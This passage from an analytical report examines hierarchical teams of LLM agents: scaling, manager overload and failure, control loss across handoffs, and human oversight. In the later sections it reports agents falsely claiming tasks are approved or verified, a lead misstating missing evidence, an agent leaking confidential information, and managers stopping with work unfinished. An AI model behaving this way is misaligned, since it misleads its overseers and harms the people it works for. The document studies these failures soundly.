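The drawback is that finding a contractor can take many messages. If an agent announces a task to 1,000 others and they all bid, it has to read 1,000 bids to award one contract. If it does this for 1,000 tasks, the team reads a million announcements and the agent reads a million bids. Smith reduced this traffic by letting managers address announcements to particular agents or state who was eligible. In a simulated network that tracked vehicles, for example, managers asked for bids only from nodes that had sensors and were in the same area. Horling and Lesser also criticize the method because a manager considers only its own contracts. It may hire an agent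 that another manager badly needs, even if others could have done the job.

### Mesh and hierarchy compared in SWARM+

The clearest measurements of a mesh against a hierarchy in large teams come from *SWARM+* (Thareja, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), a system that distributes scientific computing jobs. Each agent manages some computing resources, such as processors and memory, and the agents decide among themselves which of them will run each job. An agent proposes to take a job, the others check the proposal against any better ones, and then they confirm it. Both the check and the confirmation need a majority.

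In a mesh of N agents, every agent takes part in every decision, so the number of messages per job grows with N². In a hierarchy of G groups, coordinators first agree which group should get the job, and then the agents in that group agree which of them will run it. The number of messages then grows with (N/G)² + G². For 100 agents in ten groups, that comes to 200 instead of 10,000.

The coordinators need so few messages because they rely on summaries. Each has only the group's network connections and the largest amount of each resource available on any one machine in the group. A group could therefore look suitable for a job that needs a lot of memory and a graphics processor, even if no single machine has both. If the group fails to place the job or finish it in time, the coordinator's level takes it back and tries another group.

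| Arrangement | Agents | Average time to assign a job | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 30 | 2.79 s | – |
| Hierarchy | 30 | 0.93 s | 100% |
| Mesh | 90 | 5.95 s | about 51% |
| Mesh | 110 | – | 0% |
| Hierarchy | 110 | 1.01 s | 100% |
| Hierarchy | 250 | 24.5 s | 98.2% |
| Hierarchy | 990 | 46.1 s | 98.5% |

When both were given the same 500 jobs and 30 agents, the hierarchy was three times as fast as the mesh. With 1,000 jobs and 110 agents each, the hierarchy finished every job, while the mesh finished none. This was partly because agents restarted any decision that took more than 60 seconds, and in the mesh of 110 every decision took longer than that. With a longer limit, the mesh might have finished jobs, but very slowly.

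The hierarchy also slowed down sharply between 110 and 250 agents. The 250 agents formed 25 groups, so about 25 coordinators had to reach agreement in a mesh of their own. Thareja and colleagues blame the slowdown on group size and advise keeping groups to ten agents or fewer on every level, adding levels when a team outgrows that limit.

The advice is plausible, but the evidence for the number ten is weak. A mesh of 30 agents took only 2.79 seconds, so a mesh of 25 coordinators doesn't obviously explain a delay of 24.5 seconds. The team of 990 had a third level to keep its coordinator groups small, but it was even slower, which Thareja and colleagues attribute to delays adding up across levels. All the agents also ran on 30 virtual machines, about 33 to a machine in the largest test, and that alone may have slowed them. A better test would keep the number of agents fixed and vary only the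 size of the groups.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The SWARM+ agents follow a fixed protocol and exchange short messages with set fields, which every agent interprets the same way. They only need to agree who takes each job, and they calculate the cost of a job with a formula. Their protocol requires every agent in a group to take part in every decision, so nearly all of a mesh's channels are in use all the time. Agents that reason in prose can leave most channels unused, but their messages are longer and easier to misunderstand, and every message takes up space in a context window. The best group size for them could be smaller or larger than ten.

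Similar doubts apply to the older research on software agents. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) point out in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* that programmers fixed how those agents responded to authority, so an instruction only passed on a task. When the worker is a language model, the wording of the manager's instruction also affects what it writes.

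## When a manager is overloaded or stops working

Arranging agents in a tree limits how much each manager has to read, but every worker depends on the managers above it. A manager can fail its workers in three ways. It can be slow, so that they wait in a queue. Its history can outgrow its context window, so that it loses track of what it has assigned. Or it can stop working because it crashed, got stuck in a loop or ended its run too early.

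### A slow manager

Suppose each worker works for ten minutes, asks its manager a question and waits for the answer. The manager takes 30 seconds over each question and deals with them one at a time. A single worker would always have its answer after 30 seconds. With more workers, some questions arrive while the manager is busy. A standard queueing model, in which both times vary at random around their averages, gives these results:

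| Workers | Average time until the answer | Share of time spent working | Output, in workers who never wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 seconds | 92% | 9.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 minutes | 84% | 16.8 |
| 30 | 5.1 minutes | 66% | 19.8 |
| 100 | 40 minutes | 20% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 10 minutes | 2% | 20 |

The manager can answer two questions a minute, enough to keep 20 workers busy. Having more than 20 only makes the queue longer. In Gunther's law this effect is called contention, and its coefficient, a, is about 0.05 here.

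A manager agent can do better than this by reading several questions in one turn. But a question that arrives just after a turn starts has to wait until that turn ends, and everything the manager reads stays in its history. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that an orchestrator reasons more slowly and less well at its fiftieth step than it would have on the same problem at its tenth.

Sometimes the manager is slow because it is doing something else. According to Anthropic's documentation for agent teams, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead agent sometimes starts on tasks itself instead of waiting for the other agents. The other agents' permission requests also appear in the lead's session, where the human user has to approve them, so agents that seem to be waiting for the lead may be waiting for the human. Anthropic advises users to approve common operations in advance.

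Waiting workers use no tokens, but a long wait can still cost money. By default, Claude Code keeps a waiting worker's processed history in a cache for only five minutes. After that, the worker's next turn costs more because the model has to process the whole history again.

### A full manager

A manager in the tree reads only 5,000 tokens of reports a round, but the reports accumulate in its context window. If it also writes 500 tokens a round, a 200,000-token window is full after about 36 rounds.

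Systems respond differently when the context window is full. *MarkovSim* (2026), which compares agent systems for scientific simulation, describes one that stops. In another, for engineering, the model lost track of its constraints after repeated trial and error and could change parameters arbitrarily. Other systems cut off the oldest text or replace it with a summary. *LLM-as-Code* points out that both methods permanently destroy information, which may include a constraint from twenty steps earlier.

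The most damaging thing a manager can lose is the list of who is doing what. Suppose A, the manager of the bus report, forgets that it gave the fares chapter to C. It may assign fares to D as well, or assume that somebody is working on accidents when nobody is. An overloaded manager is harder to detect than a crashed one because each worker still has a normal order to carry out and notices nothing wrong.

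Mistakes can start before the window is full. *SPOQ* (2026), which presents a multi-agent programming system, mentions an agent that began to invent functions the code didn't contain when it had 180,000 tokens in a window of 200,000, and suggests an alert when the window is 70% full. Software may also summarise the context much earlier than users expect, though the evidence for this comes from only one user's logs. In the forum thread *Frustrated with aggressive context compaction before plan execution*, a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity found that it summarised after roughly a quarter of the advertised window. In their longest sessions with a manager, it summarised four to seven times, and the plan got lost while workers were still carrying it out.

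### A manager that stops

In the simplest case, the manager crashes. Its workers finish their current tasks, report to a manager that is no longer running, and wait. If they can take tasks from a shared list, they can continue until every remaining task depends on something only the manager can provide.

In Claude Code, the other agents run inside the lead's terminal by default, and their background work stops when the lead's process ends. Resuming the lead's session doesn't bring those agents back, and the lead may try to message agents that no longer exist.

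A manager can also stop because it mistakenly treats unfinished work as complete. Anthropic warns that this happens in agent teams and advises users to tell the lead to keep going. Martin reports that the software in the Fermat run sent the lead automatic reminders to continue. Loops are harder to detect, because a manager that keeps making the same assignment is still sending messages and passes any check that only tests whether it is running.

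### How often part of a tree is down

Suppose each manager is down 2% of the time, independently of the others. If one manager directs 1,000 workers, the whole team stops 2% of the time. In the tree of 1,000 workers, each worker has three managers above it, and all three are working 94% of the time (0.98³). At least one of the 111 managers is down 89% of the time (1 − 0.98¹¹¹).

| Level | Managers | Workers under each | Chance that at least one is down |
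|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Middle | 10 | 100 | 18% |
| Bottom | 100 | 10 | 87% |

If a worker needs every manager above it, the tree is worse than the star. An average worker loses 6% of its time in the tree, compared with 2% in the star. The whole team also stops as often as it does in the star, because the top manager is still a single point of failure.

The tree does better if a sub-team can carry on for a while without the managers further up. A worker that needs only its own manager can work 98% of the time, as in the star. Outages are more frequent than in the star, but each one stops only part of the team. The team still can't finish without the top manager, which has to combine the results.

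If every manager waits for a report from each agent directly below it, one outage at the bottom holds up the top manager, and there is an outage somewhere 89% of the time. Managers in a large tree therefore need a rule for going ahead without a report, and have to say in their own report that it is missing.

The 2% is an assumption, and it probably makes the star look more reliable than it is, because a manager with 1,000 workers is more likely to be overloaded than one with ten. If the star's manager were down more than 6% of the time, the tree would be more reliable even on the strict count. It is also doubtful that managers fail independently, since they may all run on the same model from the same company. If they always failed together, the tree and the star would be equally reliable. The length of the outages also matters. In a 50-hour run, 2% is one hour. Workers with ten minutes of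 work in hand would lose little time to 60 one-minute outages, but they would be idle for most of a single one-hour outage.

### How many failures come from the manager?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, examined failed tasks in four kinds of agent team, which did research, programming, web browsing and question answering from retrieved documents. GPT-4o was the manager in all four, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as workers. The researchers labelled each failure by hand, attributing errors in planning or in choosing a worker to the manager, and errors in using tools to the worker. Managers caused 67.7% of the failures on average, from 63.8% in web browsing to 79.0% in document retrieval, where they often failed to reconcile conflicting reports.

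Most of these failures are bad decisions rather than outages, although some managers lost track of the task and then looped or stopped early. Zhu and colleagues note that a manager can often work around a worker's mistake, but doing so gives it more to reason about. If the manager then makes a mistake of its own, the failure is counted as the manager's, even though the worker made the first mistake.

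Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found a much smaller share in 220 failures from three systems, one of which was a single agent with separate parts for planning and using tools. Managers and planners caused 18–29% of the failures, while agents that browsed the web, edited code or otherwise acted on outside systems caused about half. They blamed whichever agent acted at the point where failure became inevitable. If a checker missed an earlier error it should have caught, they blamed the checker.

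Different tasks can't explain the whole gap, because both studies used the GAIA and AssistantBench tests, and both included a team built on the same design, Magentic-One. The labelling rules probably explain a good part of it, so neither percentage is safe to apply to a new team. In two of the three systems Chen and colleagues studied, the decisive errors clustered in the first few steps, around the initial plan. A manager has little history at that point, which suggests many of these failures had little to do with a full context window.

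Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to measure the strain on a manager as it works. At each step, their manager has some probability pᵢ of choosing each of its seven workers. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how undecided it is. Entropy is zero if the manager is certain, and 2.81 bits if all seven workers are equally likely. They model its average over time as

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

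The A term represents indecision about the task, which swings up and down and fades as the manager works the task out. The β term grows as the history gets longer. Among six models, β ranged from 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 1.37 for DeepSeek V3.1, and Claude also stayed more accurate in the third and fourth steps.

If this works, it separates the difficulty of the task from the burden of the history, which a count of failures can't do. It might also give a warning before anything goes wrong. But the main fits cover only six steps, and the formula has six adjustable parameters, so a close fit proves little. The formula also can't hold for long runs, because the β term grows without limit while the entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits.

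The researchers got more informative evidence by replacing the workers' results with clean, correct ones. A fell from 3.16 to 0.49 and β from 0.47 to 0.16, so much of the manager's indecision came from what the workers had sent it. However, adding errors on purpose also lowered β, to 0.32, so β is hard to interpret as a measure of load.

A manager's own reasoning also takes up space in its context window. With GPT-5 as the manager, switching from high to low reasoning effort cut token use by about 69% and raised the share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. Newer models may handle long reasoning better.

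### Reducing the load

A smaller span reduces a manager's load but adds levels to the tree. With a span of four instead of ten, the tree needs five levels of managers, and the chance that every manager above a worker is working at a given time falls from 94% to 90%.

Shorter messages also help. *SPOQ* limits reviewers' feedback to 20 lines, which means that minor suggestions have to wait for a later task.

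Another remedy is to keep the manager's state outside its context window. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), whenever the software summarises the manager's history, it also gives the manager a summary of the workers still running, any background computations and the current task list. The manager can also look up the results of finished workers. It therefore continues the work in progress instead of restarting it.

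Claude Code similarly keeps the task list on disk, so the tasks survive when a session ends. But agents sometimes forget to mark a task as completed on the list, which blocks every task that depends on it. The list also won't include the manager's reasons for dividing the work as it did, unless the manager wrote them down.

*Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) presents a design in which the manager concentrates on one worker at a time. The manager sees that worker's full context and only a short status entry for each of the others, and the software shortens the less urgent entries if they don't fit. The manager's context window can never overflow, but the manager is slower because messages from the user have to wait until it has finished with that worker.

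### Time limits

A worker can't tell a slow manager from one that has stopped working, because while it waits, it hears nothing from either. A time limit sets how long the worker waits before trying something else, and the right limit depends on how long an answer normally takes. With 20 workers in the queueing example, an answer takes 1.9 minutes on average, so a two-minute limit would often run out while the manager was working normally. If the workers then repeat their questions, they make the queue longer, and more of them reach the limit.

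A turn limit can end a loop that a check for silence would miss, but it also cuts off long tasks that are going well.

Restarting a manager helps only if the restart removes the fault. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps given to Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the agent always recovered by doing the arithmetic itself. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results or a step taken too early, and retrying only delayed the discovery of the error. The experiment's design made this result likely, because the planted fault was still there on every retry. But a manager that restarts from its own mistaken notes has much the same problem.

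### Standby managers and elections

A standby manager is a second agent that takes over when the first one stops. If each is down 2% of the time, independently of the other, both are down only 0.04% of the time. A standby for the top manager alone adds one agent and prevents nearly all failures that affect the whole team. Standbys for all 111 managers would raise the share of time that a worker has a working manager at every level from 94% to 99.9%, but would double the number of managers.

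This assumes that the standby can take over at once, which requires it to have the information the manager had. If it reads everything the manager reads, the total amount of reading doubles and its context window fills up as fast as the manager's. Reading only the saved state at takeover is much less work, but the standby then lacks whatever the manager hadn't saved.

A standby can also leave the team with two managers. Suppose F is the standby for A on the bus report, and takes over if A is silent for two minutes. A begins a three-minute turn to read the draft chapters. After two minutes, F wrongly concludes that A has stopped working, and tells C to rewrite the fares chapter with the 2025 passenger counts. A minute later, A finishes its turn. It has not been told that F has taken over, and it tells B to rewrite the routes chapter with the 2024 counts. Both workers obey, so the report again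 has passenger counts from different years. Engineers call this split brain. A broken connection between A and F can also cause it, even if A is never slow.

A longer time limit makes split brain rarer, but leaves the workers idle for longer when A really is dead. The usual solution in distributed computing is to number each manager's term. A's orders carry the number 1 and F's the number 2, and any agent that has seen a 2 refuses orders numbered 1. B hasn't heard from F yet, so it would still accept A's orders. Sending every order through one place, such as the task list, is safer, because ordinary code there can reject A's orders as soon as F takes over. The whole team then depends on the task list, so the designer has to make it reliable.

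The workers could also elect a new manager. To prevent two winners, a candidate needs votes from more than half of the team, and members who don't answer still count toward the team's size. If a broken connection splits a team of five into groups of three and two, only the group of three can elect a manager. The other two have to stop and wait, even if one of them is the old manager. An election takes extra messages, and the winner has to drop its own work and learn what everyone else is doing. In Claude Code's agent teams, the manager (called the lead) can't be replaced during a session.

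Finally, a designer can let workers proceed without approval when the manager doesn't answer. This keeps them working, but nobody checks their work, and they have to settle conflicts among themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents currently have trouble when they must treat one another as peers with no clear hierarchy. A sensible compromise is to let workers take steps that are easy to undo, such as drafting a chapter, but make them wait for approval before taking steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting the source data.

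## What gets lost between managers and workers

A manager agent can lose information even if it never crashes or runs out of context space. It rewrites the user's request as assignments for its workers, and later rewrites their results as a report. Details can disappear in either step, and often nobody notices because the remaining text still reads well.

### A requirement on its way down

Suppose the user wants the report on the bus service to use passenger counts from 2024, except those from March, when a strike stopped most buses. The agents work in the small tree, where A directs B and E, and B directs C and D. C and D look up the counts, so the requirement has to pass from the user to A, then to B, and then to C and D.

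A asks B for the 2024 passenger counts on every route. A leaves out the strike because it looks like a detail about a single month. B splits the routes between C and D and asks each for "the passenger counts", leaving out the year because it seems obvious. C finds files for 2024 and 2025 and uses the 2025 one, while D uses the 2024 one. Both workers did what B asked, but C's counts are for the wrong year.

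B now has two conflicting sets of figures and can't tell why they differ unless the workers mention which file they used. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one worker assumes the fiscal year ends in December and another assumes March. The manager receives the conflicting results but not the assumptions behind them.

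Recent models also lose requirements in this way. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When one agent delegated a task to another, it frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened a constraint, such as a price ceiling or the need for someone's approval. The agents worked for different people or organisations and kept private documents, so the study doesn't directly test a hierarchy with one user. But the agents' interests were aligned in about three-quarters of the 488 scenarios.

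### A warning on its way up

Now suppose D discovers that the passenger counter on route 12 broke in June, so the later figures are estimates. D mentions this in its report to B. B has to combine two reports into one, and writes to A that the team has passenger counts for all 40 routes. This is true but leaves out the warning. A then tells the user that the data are complete, which is misleading.

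B's choice was reasonable given what it knew. An estimated figure for one route out of 40 looks trivial to an agent that only collects figures. The estimate matters a great deal if E is writing a recommendation to close route 12, but B may not know about that recommendation because E reports to A.

A worker's report can also be false. Suppose C has to check its totals against the bus company's accounts but can't open the file, and reports success anyway. B passes this on as fact, and the user reads that the team has verified the totals. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed" although the approval record was missing from its designated place.

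They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. A manager can also introduce a falsehood itself. One lead agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" when another agent, which the lead had never contacted, had it.

Doubts can disappear as well as facts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents in which the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

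Flat teams lose information too, because groups often fail to bring up facts that only one member knows. In tests by Kim and colleagues, teams with central coordination omitted less context. Handoffs also give managers a chance to catch mistakes. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Huang and colleagues made some of a team's agents faulty. Performance dropped by 5.5% in a hierarchy, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

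### Control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used losses like these to explain why firms can't grow without limit. The model starts with control, a, which is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If a is the same at every handoff, the fraction that remains after d handoffs is

a^d

and the control loss is 1 − a^d.

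In the tree of 1,000 workers, an instruction from the top manager passes through three handoffs. If each preserves 90% of what matters, 73% reaches the workers (0.9³). If the results lose as much on the way back up, 53% survives the round trip (0.9⁶).

These figures are averages over many requirements, but a user usually wants every requirement met. If a request has ten requirements, and each independently has a 73% chance of reaching a particular worker, that worker has a 4% chance of getting all ten.

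Williamson's formula for a firm's profit includes both this loss and the cost of the staff. In a simplified version for agents, suppose a worker's output is worth 2 units if it fully serves the user's purpose, and every agent costs 1 unit to run. The tree's 1,000 workers and 111 managers then cost 1,111 units. If each handoff preserves 90%, the output is worth 1,458 units, so the team is worth running. If each preserves 80%, the output is worth only 1,024 units, less than the team costs. With a span of ten, the most profitable tree at 90% has five levels of managers and 100,000 workers, while at 80% it has only two levels and 100 workers. Small differences in what a handoff preserves therefore matter much more in a tall tree than in a short one.

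The 90% is only an illustration. Williamson's evidence for control loss came from the psychologist Bartlett, whose subjects passed a story or a drawing from person to person. According to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl became a cat after 18 copies. This evidence doesn't carry over directly to agents, because software can copy a text exactly through any number of levels. Agents lose details when they select and rewrite, so a manager that forwards the user's exact words loses no details, though the worker can still misread the words.

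Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also argue that control loss gets worse over time. In their simulation, a boss gives orders, asks a worker for information, and bases the next orders on the slightly garbled reply. In eight out of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds and never recovered. The same could happen to a manager agent. If A doesn't know that some passenger counts are estimates, it won't ask which ones, and its next assignments will be worse. But the collapse depends heavily on the assumption that poor questions get disproportionately poor answers. In an earlier version of the model, the quality of the answers was simply proportional to the quality of the questions, and control never collapsed.

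### Can a team repair the losses?

Multiplying the percentages assumes that losses at different levels are independent and that nobody repairs them. Neither has to be true.

Suppose a request has 100 requirements, and each manager would drop ten of them if it saw the full list. If all the managers would drop the same ten, 90 requirements survive, however many levels there are. If every handoff removes a different ten, 70 survive three handoffs and 40 survive six. If the losses are independent, so that each requirement has a 10% chance of being dropped at each handoff, an average of about 73 survive three handoffs and 53 survive six. Managers that run on the same model probably agree partly on which details look unimportant. That would make the total loss smaller than the formula for independent losses predicts, but it would also make the missing details harder to recover, because a second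 manager would tend to drop them too.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn assume that nobody repairs losses, because an instruction garbled at one level is unlikely to be corrected at the next. This is reasonable if each agent sees only the message it receives, but not if it can ask a question or check the original. The table compares four cases, each starting with a 10% loss per handoff.

| What happens to the losses | Left after three handoffs | Left after six handoffs |
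|---|---|---|
| Losses are independent and nobody repairs them | 73% | 53% |
| Each receiver recovers half of what the handoff lost | 86% | 74% |
| Every handoff loses the same details | 90% | 90% |
| Workers read the request directly, and the top manager reads their results directly | 90% | 81% |

In the last row, only one handoff remains in each direction, so adding levels to the tree no longer adds to the loss.

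Clarifying questions are the simplest fix, but a worker has to notice that something is missing before it can ask. C could have noticed the two files and asked which year to use, but it had no reason to ask about the strike. Questions also take up the manager's time. Martin reports that the 999 helpers in the team that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were prompted to check with the lead if a task was unclear. With that many workers, even occasional questions can create a long queue.

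A written specification that everyone can read avoids the queue. If 1,000 workers each read a 5,000-token specification, the team reads five million tokens, but no manager has to rewrite anything. Few tasks have requirements as exact as the Fermat team's, which had a list of 60 statements to prove. A grader checked each submitted proof, so a helper that proved a garbled version of a statement couldn't have passed.

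Ordinary code can do some of the checking at handoffs. *Maat* (2026) presents software that checks an agent's output against a written contract, including whether every required field is there and whether names match from one handoff to the next. If the contract for the bus report requires a field for estimated figures, B can't leave it out. But the check won't catch a dropped warning that has no field in the contract.

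Another approach is to send the same information by more than one route. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses simulations to study dual hierarchies, among other remedies, in organisations with 3 to 11 levels. If a requirement has a 73% chance of getting through one chain of managers, it has a 93% chance of getting through at least one of two independent chains. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses redundancy to reduce mistakes in small tasks. If five agents each make a mistake 5% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Both calculations hold only if the failures are independent, but five agents that read the same incomplete assignment will all miss the same requirement.

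Economists have also disputed whether control loss has to limit a firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that it doesn't if employees can't tell when they are being monitored. Their argument concerns employees who might slack off, but B wasn't trying to avoid work when it dropped the warning about route 12. Random checks could still help a manager agent, because it would read some originals it would otherwise never see.

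### Why summaries lose information

Information theory has a precise version of the rule that a copy can't improve on its original. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose X is what a worker found, Y is the worker's report, and Z is a summary that the manager writes from the report alone. The data processing inequality then states that

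I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

No processing of the report, however clever, can tell the reader more about X than the report did.

For example, suppose exactly one of four bus depots has a faulty passenger counter, and each is equally likely to have it. Identifying the depot takes two bits of information. If D reports only that it is in the north of the city, where two of the four are, B gets one bit. If B then names one of the two northern depots in its summary, it is guessing and will be wrong half the time. B can't recover the missing bit by thinking harder about D's report.

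The inequality holds only if the manager knows nothing about X except through the report. If B opens D's data or hears from another worker, its summary can be more accurate than D's report. This helps to settle an argument over Williamson's model. Marris and Mueller claimed in 1980 that organisations with effective monitoring could grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. They are right if the manager only rereads messages, but a manager can also inspect the work itself.

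Repetition doesn't get around the inequality either, because it can't restore what the sender left out of the message. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues treat communication between agents as a noisy channel, and add detail and retries so that what the sender did include gets through.

A summary can still help, because the full reports of 1,000 workers may not fit in one manager's context window. A manager that read only the reports that fit would miss the other workers entirely, but it could learn a little about all 1,000 from ten short summaries.

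How much a summary loses also depends on the question the manager has to answer. A correct total from B is as useful as the figures for all 40 routes if A only needs the total number of passengers, but it is almost useless if A has to decide which route to close. B therefore writes a better summary if it knows what A will use it for.

Managers also need to be able to check the originals, since nobody can predict every question. In the system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe, the full data stay outside the agents' context windows. Agents normally see summaries, but can ask for other summaries, samples or outliers. A manager that asked for outliers in the bus data might find that route 12's figures stop varying after June, and so learn about the broken counter even though B hadn't mentioned it.

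### A catalogue of failures

Many researchers classify the failures of agent teams with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. They collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of what a team did, from seven software frameworks for agent teams. They built the taxonomy from 150 of these with the help of expert annotators, as Vijayaraghavan and colleagues recount. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

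| Group | Examples of failures | What it could look like in the bus report |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop | B asks for 2024 counts and C collects those for 2025 |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information or ignores another's input | B leaves out the warning about route 12 |
| Task verification | An agent checks the work badly or not at all | B accepts that C verified the totals |

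The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it describes only the traces that people labelled. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the full set of 1,642 traces.

The taxonomy is less useful for estimating how often requirements or warnings get lost. *Maat* leaves out the frequencies of individual failure modes because they differ between revisions of the study. A label also doesn't always identify which handoff failed. If C collects the wrong year's figures, someone has to read B's assignment to find out whether C ignored the requirement or never received it.

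Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because some come from how the team is organised. Later work gives this some support. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses MAST to describe errors in teams built on the newer open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Shekkizhar and colleagues' own list of 20 failure modes, for agents that represent different people or organisations, includes altered constraints, false claims of completion and missing checks. This later work reports which failures occur but not how often, so they may have become much rarer as models improved.

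Better organisation can catch some of these errors. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues put critics that could reject work at several stages of their system. Over 522 sessions with real users, the system caught more than 90% of errors before a user saw them, though that figure can only include errors that somebody eventually noticed. The checking added 38.6% in overhead.

### What the person in charge learns

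A person who reads only the top manager's report misses everything left out at the levels below. In the tree of 1,000 workers, including the person adds one more handoff in each direction, for eight in total. If each handoff preserves 90% of what matters, 43% survives the round trip (0.9⁸). A 500-token final report averages half a token per worker.

The economist Boulding warned in a 1966 lecture, quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, that the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". The person reading the bus report has a milder version of this problem. Nothing in the report suggests anything is missing, so they have no reason to ask about route 12.

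Checking only the final result may not reveal what happened either. In one scenario that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested, two agents settled a dispute over a service contract for $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. Only a separate review of the messages revealed that the seller's agent had disclosed confidential information. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking only the parts isn't enough, because every component can work as designed while their interactions cause a failure. Somebody also has to check the whole system and be able to act on what they find.

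*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that handing decisions to networks of agents leaves people with fewer opportunities for direct oversight. Anthropic notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, but a large team of agents can write more in a minute than a person can read in a day.

It also becomes hard to say who is responsible for an error. The user asked for counts from 2024, A passed the year on, B left it out, and C chose 2025 without asking. One could blame B for the omission, C for guessing, or A for not checking. Zhu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues assigned blame by different rules and reached different answers. The agents can't be held liable, so responsibility falls to the people who designed the team, put it to work and accepted its report.

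They need records to answer it, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found that final records can lose the link between an action and the instruction that authorised it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built a system that keeps such links, so a person can trace a result back to its evidence, or start from a corrected fact and find every result that relied on it. If the bus team had kept these links, the user could have found the message in which the year disappeared, but only after suspecting that something was wrong.

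A person can also read some of the workers' reports directly. If they open 20 of the 1,000 at random, they have about a 64% chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of the reports, but only a 2% chance of finding a warning that appears in one. For rare but serious warnings, the designer can let workers contact the person without going through a manager. The rule for when workers can do this has to be strict, because if each of the 1,000 raises a false alarm once in a hundred rounds, the person gets about ten every round and may start to ignore all warnings.

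## When a manager's judgement is wrong

A manager can have all the information it needs and still misjudge it. It may approve bad work or reject good work, and a mistake in its orders affects every agent below it. The main reason to accept this risk is that a manager also catches other agents' mistakes.

### What review can catch

Suppose ten workers each write one part of a report, and each part has a 5% chance of containing an error. If nobody checks the parts, the report has a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If a manager reads every part and catches 80% of the errors, the chance of an error falls to 1% for each part and about 10% for the whole report.

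A manager that runs on the same model as its workers may miss the same kinds of errors they do. If 5% of parts contain an error, and the manager can't detect half of those errors but catches 80% of the rest, 3% of parts will still contain an error.

| Review | Parts with an error | Reports with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| Manager catches 80% of errors | 1% | 10% |
| Manager can't see half of the errors and catches 80% of the rest | 3% | 26% |
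| Manager can't see half of the errors and catches all of the rest | 2.5% | 22% |

With these blind spots, the figure can't fall below 22%, however careful the manager is. Adding a second reviewer on the same model would only lower it from 26% to 23%. If the second reviewer used a different model and caught 80% of the remaining errors, the figure would fall to about 6%.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a general limit for this kind of calculation. It applies to the team's chance of failure divided by one worker's chance of an error in one part. With n workers and no review, this ratio is at most n. With a manager that catches a share d of the errors, it is at most

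n(1 − d)

For the ten workers, the limits are 10 and 2, and the exact ratios are 8.0 and 1.9. The result assumes that workers make errors independently, one surviving error spoils the whole output, and the manager is equally good at catching errors in every part. It leaves out good work the manager rejects and errors the manager adds.

A single agent that wrote all ten parts, with the same 5% chance of an error in each, would also produce a faulty report 40% of the time, so the ratio doesn't mean that teamwork creates errors. Banu notes that the formula agrees with the direction of Kim and colleagues' measurements, in which errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold under central coordination. But those averages cover too many different tasks to give a value for d.

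Another of Banu's results deals with blind spots. If a worker makes an error with probability p and the reviewer fails with probability q, the chance that both happen is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. With p at 5% and q at 20%, 1% of parts get through with an error if the failures are uncorrelated. A correlation of only 0.23 triples this to 3%, and at 0.46, the highest value possible with these rates, the reviewer misses every error.

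Even reviewers from different sources are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Running the code or looking up a figure in a database is a safer check, because these methods tend not to fail in the same places as a language model.

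### Approval in series and in parallel

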